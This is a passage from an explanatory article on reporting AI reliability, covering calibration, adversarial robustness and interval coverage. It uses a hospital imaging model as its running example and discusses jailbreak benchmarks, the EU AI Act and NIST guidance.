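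Grades under attack may also be too generous because the attacks, unlike Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks, weren't designed for each system. Version 0.5 is a draft, and MLCommons plans to improve the evaluator's accuracy and add more attacks. Publishing both grades is still more useful than publishing only their average. A system that falls from "Good" to "Poor" under attack could have the same average as one that stays at "Fair", but the two call for different precautions.

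The Artificial Analysis index includes an adversarial test but combines it with four others. If the five tests counted equally, a model that scored 0.9 on four tests and 0.4 on the adversarial one would average 0.8, the same as a model that scored 0.8 on all five. Anyone worried about jailbreaks would need to see the adversarial score separately.

The index also scores different things for different models. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, which may include filters, but runs open-weight models locally without such safety systems. This reflects how a determined attacker could use each model, but a difference in scores may come from the filters around a model as well as from the model itself.

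### What the EU AI Act and NIST keep apart

Regulators and standards bodies already treat reliability as several properties. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems, and developers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Neither calibration nor interval coverage appears in the article. A standard could include them among the accuracy metrics, but a developer could also declare "84% accuracy" without saying how far to trust the model's confidence.

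NIST's risk framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. One is that a system should be "valid and reliable". The other six are safety, fairness (which includes keeping harmful bias under control), protection of privacy, security together with resilience, transparency together with accountability, and how well people can explain and interpret what the system does.

NIST puts accuracy and general robustness under "valid and reliable". It puts adversarial examples under security, as the EU's Act does. Neither has a separate heading for calibration or interval coverage. NIST doesn't combine the characteristics into a score. It expects trade-offs between them and notes that their importance depends on the setting.

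Drawing on Corso and colleagues' results, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that a single technical specification or test for reliability would be a mistake. It wants people setting requirements to start with how a model will be used, then decide which properties matter for that use and how to test them. Resistance to tampering, for example, is usually less important for medical imaging than for content moderation, where people have an obvious reason to fool the system.

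NIST has also drafted voluntary guidance on testing language models with automated benchmarks. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by the agent study's team, recommends reporting a separate score for each dimension, along with the variation between runs and the effect of changed inputs. It also recommends reporting the worst outcomes and the range of severity, because an average can hide a rare disaster. These proposals would make a reliability score much easier to interpret, but they follow the team's four dimensions, so they don't cover intervals.

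### What an adequate report contains

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability is meaningful only if it defines failure, specifies the operating conditions and documents the evidence. For the hospital's model, that would produce three separate results. With figures from the earlier examples, a short report might contain:

| Property | Result | Details needed to interpret it |
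|---|---|---|
| Calibration | ECE of 0.05 for the top answer | 1,000 unaltered scans, two bins; 95% confidence is 5 points too high, 70% is 5 points too low; Brier score 0.132; discrimination 0.63 |
| Robustness | 30% adversarial accuracy | 84% without attack; every pixel may change by up to 8/255; attacker knows the model; two attacks tried; 18% certified for the same changes |
| Coverage | 90% for nominal 90% intervals | 1,000 unaltered scans, threshold from 500 others; intervals 6 mm wide; 98% for lesions under 30 mm, 20% for larger ones |

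For calibration, the report has to specify which probabilities were checked, because a hospital that acts on the probability of malignancy needs a separate result for that label. It also has to include the number of scans and the binning method, so that readers can judge how much of the ECE could be noise. It needs the direction of the error as well, because overconfidence keeps doubtful scans away from the second radiologist, while underconfidence gives that radiologist extra work. Finally, it has to show whether the confidence helps tell right answers from wrong ones. If the supplier had given every scan 84% confidence, the ECE would be zero and the Brier score would be 0.134, hardly worse than the 0.132 here, but discrimination would fall from 0.63 to 0.5.

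A report that gives a robustness figure should also state the threat model: which changes the attacker may make, how large they may be and what the attacker knows. It should name the attacks and say whether anyone designed one specifically for this model, since 30% is only an upper bound that a stronger attack could lower. A certified figure adds a lower bound if it covers the same changes. For a language model, the report should also give the number of attempts or the computation allowed per request, and say who or what judged whether answers were harmful.

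The supplier should report nominal and measured coverage alongside the width of the intervals or the size of the sets. It should also give the number of held-out cases, so that readers can judge how much the true coverage could differ from the target by chance. In this example, the most important figure is the 20% coverage for large lesions, which the overall 90% hides. The supplier should also say whether it chose the groups in advance and how many cases each contains, because a search through many small groups will find a bad result by chance.

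All three results need a date, a software version and a description of the patients and scanners. The ECE and coverage above apply only to unaltered scans, so a hospital that fears tampering should also ask for both measured on scans altered by an attack. If the supplier expects new scanners or a different mix of patients, it should report results for those conditions separately instead of averaging them with the existing results.

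Pan and colleagues also ask that any count of failures be reported with the amount of use. Ten reported errors could come from 100 scans or 100,000, and nobody can calculate an error rate without knowing the number of scans.

Which results need to be measured again depends on what changes in the system. If the supplier retrains the classifier, the hospital needs new calibration and robustness figures, but the diameter intervals stay the same if the regression model does. If the supplier changes only the classifier's temperature, the classifier still gives every input the same label, including attacked inputs, so its true robust accuracy doesn't change. Its confidence does change, and its prediction sets may too, so the hospital would have to measure calibration again and, if it uses adaptive prediction sets, set a new threshold before relying on their coverage.
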